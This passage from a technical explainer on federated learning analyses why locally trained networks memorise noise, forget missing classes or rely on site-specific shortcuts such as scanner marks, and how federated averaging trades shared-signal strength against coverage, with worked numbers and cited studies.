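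At the start of training the output is close to zero, so every $g_i$ is about ½. A filter that pushes the output towards +1 and starts with a small positive response to $\mu_k$ responds to the signal patches of the 50 or so examples labelled +1. One step raises its signal coefficient by 50 × ½ × 4 / (100 × 50) = 0.02. If it also responds to the noise of one particular example with that label, its coefficient for that noise rises by ½ × 1000 / (100 × 50) = 0.1. The noise coefficient for a single example grows five times as fast as the signal coefficient, even though 50 examples contribute to the signal's growth.

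The network soon gets each training example right, largely because of that example's own noise. Then $g_i$ falls towards zero, and since the growth of the signal coefficient also depends on $g_i$, the filters stop learning the signal too. Training error reaches zero even if the filters have learned little of the signal. Kou and colleagues prove that the ratio of the signal coefficient to the total of the noise coefficients stays roughly constant throughout training, so in this model stopping early or training longer changes the balance little.

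The effect on new data is easier to see with a simpler classifier. It adds the two patches of each training input together, multiplies the result by the label, and sums over the training set. The total is $n\mu + \sum_i y_i\xi_i$. To classify an input, it adds the two patches and takes the sign of the inner product with this total. With the simulation's numbers, the inner product, counted as positive when it favours the correct label, has these parts:

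| Tested on | From the signal | From the example's own noise | Random part (standard deviation) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training example | 400 | 1000 | 316 | almost 0% |
| A new example, same client | 400 | 0 | 316 | 10% |
| A new example, client with an orthogonal signal | 0 | 0 | 316 | 50% |

A training example gets most of its score from its own noise, because the classifier's total includes that noise. Even without any signal, the classifier would label about 99.9% of its training examples correctly. A new example's noise is not in the total, so the classifier labels it correctly only if the signal's contribution of 400 outweighs a random contribution of typical size 316.

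The 400 is $n\|\mu\|^2$ and the 316 is $\sigma^2\sqrt{nd}$. The square of their ratio is

$$\frac{n\,\|\mu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d}=\frac{100\times 2^4}{1^4\times 1000}=1.6$$

Kou and colleagues prove that this quantity also determines how well the two-layer network does on new data from its client. They allow a fraction $p$ of the labels to be wrong, so no classifier can be expected to have a test error below $p$. In every case, the training loss gets as close to zero as desired. If the quantity is above a certain constant, the test error is at most $p$ plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the quantity grows. If it is below another constant, the test error is at least $p + 0.1$. Huang and colleagues' theorem on local training uses the same quantity but assumes that all labels are correct.

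The value of 1.6 illustrates the theory but does not test it. The theorems leave the constants unspecified, so they cannot be used to predict an error from 1.6. They also assume that $d$ is at least of order $n^2$, which is 10,000 here, ten times the simulation's $d$. This assumption limits interference between examples. Two noise vectors typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of their squared length, so in the worst case the noise of all $n$ examples overlaps with that of a single one by about $n/\sqrt{d}$. The proofs require this to be small, but it is 3.2 in the simulation.

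In the simulation all 20 clients had the same signal, so differences in signal could not cause a drop in performance. The local model still fitted its training data but did much worse on new data than the federated model, because averaging weakens the memorised noise relative to a shared signal. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with $d=8000$, and federated averaging again did better. In that experiment the quantity is 0.2, $d$ is still below 10,000, and the simpler classifier would have an error of 33%.

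Kou and colleagues ran a broader simulation with 20 training examples, 10% of them wrongly labelled, signal lengths from 1 to 11 and $d$ from 100 to 1100. Training loss fell below 0.01 in every setting, but only some of the networks had low test error. With a signal of length 5 and $d=100$, where the quantity is 125, test error reached 10%, the lowest possible. That setting does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions either, which suggests that the pattern holds beyond the cases the proof covers.

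A signal half as strong needs 16 times as many examples, because the signal's length is raised to the fourth power and the number of examples only to the first. A hospital's model trained on a few hundred images of a faint sign is therefore much more prone to memorisation than one trained on as many images of an obvious sign. Memorisation also fits the results of Hussaini and colleagues, whose local MNIST models did worse than federated averaging even when all clients had identical distributions.

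### Classes with no examples

In the model of Huang and colleagues, every client has both labels. When a client lacks a whole class, the last layer of the network causes a failure of its own. A classifier computes a score $s_c$ for each class $c$, which is the inner product of a weight vector $w_c$ with $h$, the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the input. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_b e^{s_b}$. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, write the gradient step for $w_c$ as a pull and a push:

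$$w_c\;\leftarrow\; w_c+\eta\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(1-p_{i,c})\,h_i\;-\;\eta\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq c}p_{i,c}\,h_i$$

The first sum pulls $w_c$ towards the features of class $c$'s examples, and the second pushes it away from the features of all other classes' examples. If class $c$ has no examples, the first sum is empty, so $w_c$ is only pushed away.

Suppose a client has equal numbers of healthy and pneumonia lung images and none of tuberculosis, but its network has a score for each of the three. Let each score be a single number that is the same for every image. The rule above then applies with $h=1$, and the table below averages it over the images and uses a step size of 1. All three probabilities start at one third. The pneumonia images raise the pneumonia score by 1 − ⅓ and the healthy images lower it by ⅓, so on average it rises by ⅙. The healthy score rises by the same amount. Every image lowers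 the tuberculosis score by ⅓.

| Step | Healthy score | Pneumonia score | Tuberculosis score | Probability of tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.33 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.57 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.74 | 14% |

The decline slows as the probability shrinks, but nothing ever reverses it, and after 100 steps the probability is below 1%.

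In a real network the scores depend on the image, but a tuberculosis image often still doesn't get a high tuberculosis score. In many image networks the features in $h$ are never negative, because they have passed through the same kind of cut-off as the filters above. As long as the earlier layers stay the same, moving $w_c$ away from one image's features then lowers the class's score or leaves it unchanged on every other image, including images of the missing class. Li and colleagues add that training never pushes the weights of the classes the client does have away from the features of the missing ones, so nothing stops a tuberculosis image from getting a high pneumonia score. For these reasons, a model trained only on 3s and 7s labels every digit as a 3 or a 7.

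Local training can also erase what a model has already learned. In *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024) took a global model that could recognise the classes of CIFAR-10 and trained it further on one client's images, which lacked six of the ten classes. Accuracy on the missing classes dropped sharply, for one of them almost to zero.

With FedLC, a method designed for unequal class sizes, a client's model still often labelled images from classes that were missing or rare in its data as one of its common classes. FedLC weights each class's term in the softmax by the class's share of the client's data, so a missing class gets a weight of zero and drops out of the loss. The loss then no longer directly pushes down the scores of missing classes, but nothing in it preserves what the model knew about them.

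Guo and colleagues propose keeping a client's outputs for classes missing from its data close to those of the global model. This helps only if the client has a global model to copy. A client training alone has no source of training signal for those classes, however it changes its loss.

### Overlapping signals and other things the model leaves out

In the model, each client has one signal, and any two clients' signals are either identical or orthogonal. Real clients usually share part of what distinguishes their classes. For example, the local models of De Luna and colleagues did clearly better than guessing on all 15 people's activities, so different people's signals must overlap.

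We can estimate the effect of overlapping signals with the simpler classifier. If the signals of clients A and B have the same length and their inner product is half of $\|\mu\|^2$, the signal adds 200 to the score of an example from B, compared with 400 for an example from A. The random part is still 316, so the error is 26% at B, compared with 10% on new data from A. Increasing A's training set from 100 examples to 1,000 lowers the error at B to about 2%, whereas it would stay at 50% if the signals were orthogonal.

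Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, extend the theory to overlapping signals. Their model has two tasks with signals $u + v_1$ and $u + v_2$, where the shared part $u$ is orthogonal to $v_1$ and $v_2$. One network trains on the first task, and a second network inherits some of its filters and then trains on the second task. When $u$ is strong and the first task has plenty of data with little noise, the inherited filters bring the second network's error close to the best possible, even if the second task has too little data to learn from alone. When $u$ is weak, inheriting filters can do harm, because the inherited weights are large and amplify the second task's noise without responding to its signal. In their simulations with no shared signal, the second network was less accurate than one trained from scratch.

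Another experiment tested the theory on photographs. A network trained from scratch to separate two CIFAR-10 classes reached 90.8% accuracy. When it inherited weights from a larger network trained on four other classes, it reached 94.2%, and with eight other classes 97.2%. The gain grew with the amount of data used to train the larger network, as the theory predicts. The experiment does not measure how well the larger network would do on the two-class task without further training, which is the situation of a local model at another client.

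The model also leaves out that a client's data usually contain several features that predict the label, some of which may work only at that client. Huang and colleagues note two further limits, which are that their data follow one particular pattern and that they train with gradient descent on all the data at once, whereas most networks train on small random batches. The argument about directions also holds for small batches, since a step on any batch still adds only multiples of the training inputs. But it may fail with Adam, a very common optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight separately and can therefore move a filter in directions that no training input contains.

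The argument also carries over in part to deeper networks. In the first layer of any network, the gradient is a combination of training inputs, so plain gradient descent cannot change that layer's response to a direction absent from all of them. Later layers are much harder to analyse because they take their inputs from earlier layers. The model assumes small initial weights, so that training changes the filters substantially, whereas in extremely wide networks the weights can stay close to their starting values. *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* (2025) reports that differences between clients then matter less to federated averaging.

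The most important omission in practice may be pretraining. The error of one half on an orthogonal signal depends on the initial weights being random and small. A client that starts from a network pretrained on a large, varied collection of images already has filters that respond to many patterns, possibly including the other client's signal.

Yoo and colleagues tested how similarity between training and test classes affects deeper networks, starting from both random and pretrained weights. They trained standard image networks on cars, birds, shop products or clothing, then checked whether each image from a new class had its nearest neighbour, measured by the network's features, in the same class. In 29 of 32 comparisons, the networks did better on new classes of the kind of object they had trained on. Adding images from all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, gave no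 clear advantage over adding only the related classes.

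## Cues that work at one site only, and tests to tell the causes apart

A local model can also fail on other clients' data because it relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not at other clients. Unlike memorised noise, a shortcut still works on new data from the same client, so testing on that client's held-out data will not expose it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists cues that medical networks have learned, including the make of an MRI scanner, ink on a patient's skin, chest drains and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. Patient records contain such cues too, and *Toward universal representations of the living* describes a warning system that relies on how often one hospital's staff order blood tests.

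### A scanner mark that beats the true sign

Suppose hospitals A and B have the same number of X-rays, and half of each hospital's images show pneumonia. Some scanners print a small mark on the image. At A, staff mostly use those scanners for very sick patients, so the mark agrees with the label 95% of the time. At B, it agrees 50% of the time, no better than chance. The true sign of pneumonia, a faint shadow in the lung, agrees with the label 80% of the time at both hospitals.

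| Rule | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the mark | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Follow the sign | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the mark at A and the sign at B | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

A network can use both cues at once. Let $m$ be +1 if the mark points to pneumonia and −1 if not, and let $s$ be the same for the sign. If the two cues err independently, the score that minimises the loss at A adds up their log-odds:

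$$m\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}+s\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20}=2.94\,m+1.39\,s$$

A positive score means pneumonia. When the cues disagree, the mark always determines the answer, and the sign affects only the network's confidence. A network trained only at A therefore reaches 95% accuracy at A and 50% at B, even though it has learned the sign.

Relying on the mark is the right choice for A's own data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for linear regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss on the training distribution. Learning speed also matters. In the theoretical model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network learns a spurious feature faster than the true one if the spurious feature is frequent and stronger, and its outputs then depend mostly on that feature.

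Under a shared objective, the mark's weight drops to 0.97, because the mark agrees with the label only 72.5% of the time over both hospitals, while the sign keeps its weight of 1.39. The model now follows the sign whenever the two disagree and scores 80% at both hospitals, which is a 15-point drop for A on its own data. If A held more than two thirds of the images, the mark would agree with the label more than 80% of the time overall, and the model would follow the mark again.

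The last row of the table shows a solution that does even better on the shared objective. If the network can recognise the hospital from the image, it can use the mark for A and the sign for B. Its accuracy at a third hospital then depends on whether that hospital's images look more like A's or B's.

Cues can also cancel across clients. *Every Client Is an Environment* (2026) simulates a spurious feature whose effect is $\bar c+\delta$ at half the clients and $\bar c-\delta$ at the other half. Local training is biased at each client, but a shared model recovers the true signal when $\bar c$ is zero. The scanner mark does not cancel, because it helps at A and is useless at B. To cancel, it would have to agree with the label only 5% of the time at B.

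### A bound on the error at another client

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly a classifier with two possible answers can do on a new distribution. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of models that training could produce, $\varepsilon_S(h)$ the error of model $h$ on the source distribution (the client that trained it) and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error on the target (the other client). Then

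$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

$$d(D_S,D_T)=2\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_S[h\ne h']-\Pr_T[h\ne h']\big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the model with the smallest combined error. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two models disagree on the target. That rate is at most $d/2$ higher than their disagreement rate on the source, which is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

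The first term is the client's error on its own data, which it can measure locally. The second is the distance between the two clients' distributions, measured using models in $\mathcal H$. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two clients' examples apart, which requires images from the other client but not their labels. If the classifier does no better than chance, the distance is near zero. If it is always right, $d/2$ is 1 and the bound is useless, since no error exceeds 1.

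The third term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best joint model, and computing it requires labels from both clients. Suppose the images at two other hospitals have the same distribution as A's, but one hospital labels them as A does and the other reverses every label. The first two terms are the same for both hospitals. With reversed labels, though, any model's error at A and its error at the other hospital sum to 1, so $\lambda$ is 1. A cannot tell which hospital it is dealing with from its own data, even if it also has the other hospital's unlabelled images.

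In the scanner example, let $\mathcal H$ contain only "follow the mark" and "follow the sign". The two rules disagree on 23% of images at A and 50% at B, so $d/2$ is 0.27. Following the sign gives the lowest combined error, so $\lambda$ = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The bound at B is therefore 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.4 = 0.72 for the mark and 0.2 + 0.27 + 0.4 = 0.87 for the sign. The true errors at B are 0.5 and 0.2, so the bound holds for both rules but is lower for the mark, which has the higher error. The last two terms are the same for every model in $\mathcal H$, so the bound ranks models only by their error on A's data. It shows what a client would need to know, but it doesn't help the client choose a model that will transfer.

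### Documented cases

In an early example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested the networks on new images from the same places and from Indiana University. The table gives AUROC for pneumonia.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai combined |
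|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The pooled model's score of 0.931 is misleading. Within each hospital, it was about as good as that hospital's own model. But 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image was enough to score 0.861 on the combined set. A separate network identified the correct hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image helped the network do this, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

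Zech and colleagues then varied the shortcut by changing the pneumonia rate at each hospital. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana set has only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the gap of 0.26 is far too large to be chance. Pooling data from hospitals with such different rates had led the network to recognise the site and use it to predict pneumonia.

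One client can also contain several sites. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A network trained at a single hospital can therefore learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

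More recent work finds the problem in other kinds of data. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, used 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, heart traces, lung sounds and discharge notes. The average AUROC was 0.87 on the source's own data and 0.68 at another site. They also propose a test that needs no outside data. It trains a second model on examples whose pixels, time points or letters are in random order, which destroys anatomy and meaning but keeps such things as overall brightness. The estimate for another site is

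$$\text{AUROC at home}-\text{AUROC on shuffled data}+0.5$$

For CT scans of scarred lungs, this gave 0.95 − 0.85 + 0.5 = 0.60, and the model scored 0.66 at the other site. The estimate is sometimes poor. It was 0.52 for heart traces, where the true score was 0.70, and for one X-ray collection the plain score at home was a better predictor. Shuffling can miss a cue that depends on shape, and it can count a real sign as a shortcut if disease changes the overall brightness. A client with no access to other data can still use the estimate as a warning.

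A shortcut can come from the client's own software. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, graded liver scarring from 460 MRI examinations on three scanners. One of their models, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), had an AUROC of 0.726 for cirrhosis on the third scanner when its training data included all three, but 0.171 when they trained it on only the first two. They traced the gap to an error that had cropped the liver out of 115 examinations and set most of the features to zero. Of the affected patients, 74 of the 93 on the first two scanners had cirrhosis, but none of the 22 on the third did, so a model that learned from the first two to link the zeros with cirrhosis would be misled on the third. After they repaired the error, the AUROC was 0.568 with all three scanners in the training data and 0.519 with only the first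 two.

A model that lacks the right feature scores an AUROC of about 0.5, the same as guessing. A score of 0.171 is far below that, which means the model has learned something that predicts the label in reverse at the other site.

### A dialysis model, and what an asymmetry can show

Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, predicted whether patients would survive a slow form of dialysis used for people too ill for the usual kind. A model trained on patient records from UCLA had an AUROC of 0.835 on new UCLA patients and 0.633 at Cedars-Sinai, another Los Angeles hospital. They report "the opposite behavior" for a model trained at Cedars-Sinai, meaning that it did well there and worse at UCLA.

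The cause of the drop is uncertain. One of the model's inputs was the number of times staff had measured something, which could reflect local habits as much as illness. But missing data may be a simpler explanation. UCLA had more laboratory tests on record, and where Cedars-Sinai lacked a feature, the researchers filled it in with the average (or most common) value from the training data. A model that depends on a missing test would do badly even if that test predicted survival well. Zamanzadeh and colleagues suggest differences in data collection as the cause.

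If transfer between two clients works better in one direction than the other, a shortcut is one possible reason. In the scanner example, a model trained at B would learn only the sign and score 80% at both hospitals, whereas A's model falls from 95% at A to 50% at B. Missing classes can produce the same pattern if one client has every class and the other has only some. Different test sets can also produce it, since one hospital's patients may be easier to classify.

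In the results of Zech and colleagues, the Mount Sinai model lost 0.085 when it moved to the NIH, and the NIH model lost 0.055 when it moved to Mount Sinai. Comparing these losses is misleading because the NIH test set seems to have been harder. The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.733 on it and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's. On the NIH test set, the Mount Sinai model was only 0.033 behind the NIH's own, whereas on the Mount Sinai test set the NIH model was 0.107 behind the local model. To compare transfer in the two directions, a client should compare each outside model with the local model on the same test data.

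### Five tests

The tests below separate the causes and work best in this order. Refitting a layer can also correct errors caused by wrong class proportions, but reweighting detects that problem with less work, so it comes first. All the tests except the second need some labelled data from the other client, and the second is much more useful with such data.

| Test | Missing class or feature | Memorised noise | Shortcut | Different class proportions |
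|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recall by class at the other client | Near zero for a missing class | Low, and low at home too | Depends on whether the cue is present | High for classes common at home, low for the rest |
| 2. Training on more local data | High at home, flat elsewhere | Rises at home and elsewhere | High at home, flat elsewhere | Flat in both places |
| 3. Reweighting for class proportions | Little change | Little change | Little change | Most of the gap closes |
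| 4. Refitting the last layer | Little gain for a missing feature | Small gain | Large gain | No more gain than from test 3 |
| 5. Removing the suspected cue | Little change | Little change | Falls at home, rises elsewhere | Little change |

Recall by class is the share of each class's examples that the model labels correctly. A class that the client never had should have a recall of about zero. Once the client suspects a cue, it should also split each class by whether the cue is present. In the scanner example, A's model has an overall recall of 50% at B, but it finds every pneumonia case whose mark points to pneumonia and none of the others.

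To check whether the model is short of data, the client trains on a quarter, half and all of its data, and scores each model on the same held-out sets from itself and the other client. If accuracy on its own held-out set is still rising when it uses all its data, the model needs more data, and memorised noise is a likely cause of the failure elsewhere. If accuracy also rises on the other client's set, the clients probably share part of the signal. This test cannot distinguish a missing feature from a shortcut, because more data from the same client fixes neither.

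**Class proportions.** If only the class proportions differ, the client can multiply the model's probability for each class by that class's share at the other client, divide by its share in the client's own data, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two classes this only moves the threshold, so AUROC stays the same. A good AUROC with poor accuracy therefore suggests that the threshold is the problem. In the liver study, Pritha and colleagues' deep network had an accuracy of 39.1% for cirrhosis on the second scanner at the default threshold, no better than calling every patient free of cirrhosis. With a threshold tuned on that scanner's labels, it reached 73.9%. Tuning and testing on the same labels inflates the second figure, but not enough to explain the whole 35-point gain.

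**Refitting the last layer.** The client freezes the rest of the network and trains a new last layer on a few dozen labelled examples from the other client. If accuracy jumps, the earlier layers already had a useful feature and the old last layer gave it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that this is common. They trained networks to tell land birds from water birds on photographs in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. In the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds nearly as well as a network trained without the backgrounds, which scored 95.5%, but it still relied on the background when there was one.

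The refitting examples must come from somewhere the cue fails. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the benefit comes mainly from better balance among the combinations of label and cue. Refitting on data with the same imbalance as the training set gave no improvement, so A would learn nothing by refitting on its own spare images. The test also needs a control, which fits a new last layer on the original pretrained network using the same few examples. If the control does equally well, the useful features came from pretraining and the test is weak evidence about local training.

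A failed refit is harder to interpret. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained networks on clean images and on images with a cue, then swapped blocks of layers between the two kinds of training. They found damage throughout the network, with early layers mostly encoding the cue and later layers mostly losing the true features. A refit can therefore fail because the client's data never had the feature or because learning the shortcut suppressed it. Even a successful refit can leave a model susceptible to the cue, as Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*

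**Removing the cue.** The client covers the suspected cue, such as a scanner mark, in test images from both sites. If the model was using it, accuracy falls on the client's own images and rises on the other site's. The network may treat a blank patch as "no mark", but swapping marks between images avoids this. Covering one spot can also fail because the cue is spread across the whole image, as it was in the NIH images. For cues inside the body, *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds or removes one finding in a chest X-ray while largely preserving the others.

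Checking whether a classifier can identify the hospital from the network's features is not a substitute for this test. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that such a check shows only that the features contain the cue, and that proving the model relies on it takes a controlled change to the cue. Pritha and colleagues have evidence for this. They could identify the scanner from every set of features they tested, but across 13 of those sets, the accuracy of that identification had no clear relation to how well the model worked on a new scanner.

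### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. Clinic A has trained a network on 4,000 X-rays, half of them with pneumonia, to detect the disease. The network is 94% accurate on the clinic's own data. Hospital B has labelled 400 images, 100 of them with pneumonia, and the network is 59% accurate there.

| Model tested at B | Recall, pneumonia | Recall, healthy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
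| As trained | 55% | 60% | 57.5% |
| After reweighting for class proportions | 41% | 73% | 57% |
| With a new last layer | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| As trained, with the scanner mark covered | 78% | 76% | 77% |

The network has some recall on both classes, so A's data is not missing a class. With 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 training images, accuracy on A's own data is 92%, 93% and 94%, while accuracy at B is 59%, 58% and 59%, so memorised noise is unlikely to be the main problem. Reweighting raises overall accuracy at B to 65% because B has more healthy patients, but it improves recall on one class only by lowering it on the other, and 65% is still below the 75% accuracy of calling every patient healthy.

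The clinic then refits the last layer on 60 of B's images, half of them with pneumonia, and tests it on the other 340, where average recall rises to 80%. With the same 60 images, a new last layer on the pretrained network that A started from reaches only 63%, so A's training taught the network a useful sign. The pneumonia recall of 81% was measured on 70 images and could easily be off by 10 points, but the rise from 55% is much larger than that.

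This leaves a shortcut as the best explanation, and the clinic suspects the mark that its bedside scanner prints. At B, the network finds 90% of the pneumonia cases that have a mark and 20% of those that do not. Covering the mark raises average recall at B to 77% and lowers accuracy on A's own data from 94% to 82%. The remaining 5-point gap between the sites could come from differences in how pneumonia looks at B, a second cue or chance, and 400 images are too few to tell which.

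## What federated averaging adds

Unlike local training, federated averaging can bring features from other clients' data into a client's model and weaken the noise that the client would otherwise memorise. But it also weakens any feature that only one client has.

### One round of averaging

In the signal and noise model of Huang and colleagues, a client's training steps add to each filter some of the client's signal vector, which predicts the label, and some of the noise from each training example. Suppose 20 clients start a round from the same weights, and each client's local steps add one unit of its signal and one unit of each example's noise.

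The server then averages the 20 copies. The noise from one of client A's examples is only in A's copy, so the average contains 1/20 of a unit of it. A signal that all 20 clients share is in every copy, so the average keeps the full unit. If only five clients share a signal, the average contains 5/20 of a unit.

The next round starts from this average. Client A adds another unit of its example's noise, bringing its copy to 1.05, while the other 19 copies still contain 0.05 each. The new average is (1.05 + 19 × 0.05) / 20 = 0.10. Each cell below gives the amount in a client's copy just before averaging, followed by the amount in the average.

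| Round | Noise of one example | Signal that 5 clients share | Signal that all 20 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, then 0.05 | 1.00, then 0.25 | 1, then 1 |
| 2 | 1.05, then 0.10 | 1.25, then 0.50 | 2, then 2 |
| 3 | 1.10, then 0.15 | 1.50, then 0.75 | 3, then 3 |

A client training alone would have three units of signal and three of noise after three rounds. Steady growth like this occurs only early in training, while the network's confidence is still low on every example. Huang and colleagues prove that the balance between signal and noise from this early phase persists until the training loss is close to zero. In their small experiment with two clients that shared a signal, the memorised noise dropped sharply at every averaging, while the signal kept rising.

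The federated model still fits all the training data eventually, but it takes about $K$ times as many steps to memorise the noise, where $K$ is the number of clients. A shared signal keeps growing in the meantime.

Averaging 20 local models reduces the total noise by a factor of about √20 ≈ 4.5. Each piece of noise shrinks by a factor of 20, but the global model contains noise from every client's examples. With 100 examples per client, a local model has 100 pieces of noise of size 1. They point in random directions, so their combined size is about √100 = 10. The average has 2,000 pieces of size 1/20, with a combined size of about √2000 / 20 ≈ 2.2.

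### How many clients must share a signal

Huang and colleagues measure how much client $k$ has in common with the others by

$$\chi_k=\sum_{k'=1}^{K}\frac{\langle \mu_k,\mu_{k'}\rangle}{\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

Each term is 1 if the two clients have the same signal and 0 if their signals are orthogonal, which are the only two cases in the model. So $\chi_k$ is the number of clients, including client $k$, that have client $k$'s signal. It ranges from 1 to $K$.

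Averaging multiplies the signal by $\chi_k/K$ and the total noise by $1/\sqrt K$, so the ratio of signal to noise changes by a factor of $\chi_k/\sqrt K$. The quantity that decides how well a local model does on its own client's new data, $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma^4 d)$, depends on the square of that ratio. For the global model it becomes

$$\frac{n\,\chi_k^2\,\|\mu\|^4}{K\,\sigma^4 d}$$

Huang and colleagues prove that if this value is above some constant, the global model's error on client $k$'s new data is at most $e^{-c\,\times\,\text{value}}$, where $c$ is another constant.

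In their main simulation, the local value was 1.6. The table shows the value for the global model with the same settings (20 clients with 100 examples each). The last column gives the error of the simpler classifier from the section on local training, which multiplies each training example by its label and sums the results. Here the server averages the 20 clients' sums.

| Model | Value | Error of the simpler classifier |
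|---|---|---|
| Local | 1.6 | 10% |
| Global, no other client shares the signal | 0.08 | 39% |
| Global, 4 clients share it | 1.28 | 13% |
| Global, 5 clients share it | 2 | 8% |
| Global, 10 clients share it | 8 | 0.2% |
| Global, all 20 share it | 32 | almost 0% |

Averaging raises the value if $\chi_k^2/K$ is greater than 1, that is, if $\chi_k > \sqrt K$. With 20 clients, $\sqrt K$ is about 4.5, so averaging helps a client on its own data if at least five clients, including itself, share its signal. With 100 clients, at least 11 must share it. The required number grows with $K$, but the required share falls from a quarter to about a tenth.

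When all clients share a signal, the local formula gives the global value if $nK$ examples replace $n$. In the simulation this is 2,000 × 16 / 1,000 = 32. Averaging then helps each client as much as pooling all the data would. This is consistent with the large gains that Hussaini and colleagues found when all clients had the same distribution.

The theorem does not cover partly overlapping signals, but the analysis of the simpler classifier does. Suppose the inner product of any two clients' signals is half of $\|\mu\|^2$. Then $\chi_k$ is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the error is about 0.15%, compared with 10% for local training. Many clients with moderate overlap can therefore help as much as ten clients with identical signals.

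The constants in the theorem are unknown, so 32 and 1.6 cannot be converted into error rates for the network, and the true crossover may not be at exactly $\sqrt K$. *A Large-Dimensional Analysis of Least-Squares Federated Learning via Generalized Total Variation Minimization* (Schnoor and Tiomoko, 2026) derives exact formulas for a simpler kind of collaboration, in which clients fit linear models by least squares. Each client keeps its own model, and a penalty pulls the models of connected clients together. The formulas quantify the same trade-off, in which a stronger penalty reduces each client's noise but adds bias when the clients differ.

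### What the simulations found

In the main simulation, where all 20 clients had the same signal, the global model was far more accurate on new data than the local one. Huang and colleagues trained the clients for 100 rounds, with five passes over their data in each, and tested the models on 2,000 new examples per client. The global model was also more accurate in the repeat with $d=8000$, where the global value is 4 and the local value is 0.2. Averaging would cut the simpler classifier's error in that repeat from 33% to 2%.

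Another simulation divided the 20 clients into groups of one, three, six and ten. The clients in each group shared a signal orthogonal to those of the other groups. The global values for the four groups are 0.08, 0.72, 2.88 and 8, so the formula predicts that only the two larger groups do better than they would by training alone. Huang and colleagues report that the global model's accuracy rose with group size, which fits this pattern. A server can limit the loss for small groups by averaging mainly among similar clients, as the next section explains.

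### Wider coverage at the cost of strength

The $\sqrt K$ condition applies only to a client's own data. Federated averaging can help on other clients' data even when no two clients share a signal, because the global model contains a little of every signal.

Suppose each of the 20 clients has 5,000 examples and a signal orthogonal to all the others. The local value is 80, so a local model is almost perfect on its own client's data, but it is right only half the time on any other client's data. The global value is 80 / 20 = 4 on every client. The table gives the errors of the simpler classifier for three amounts of data per client.

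| Examples per client | Local model, own data | Local model, another client | Global model, any client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 39% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 50% | 26% |
| 5,000 | almost 0% | 50% | 2% |

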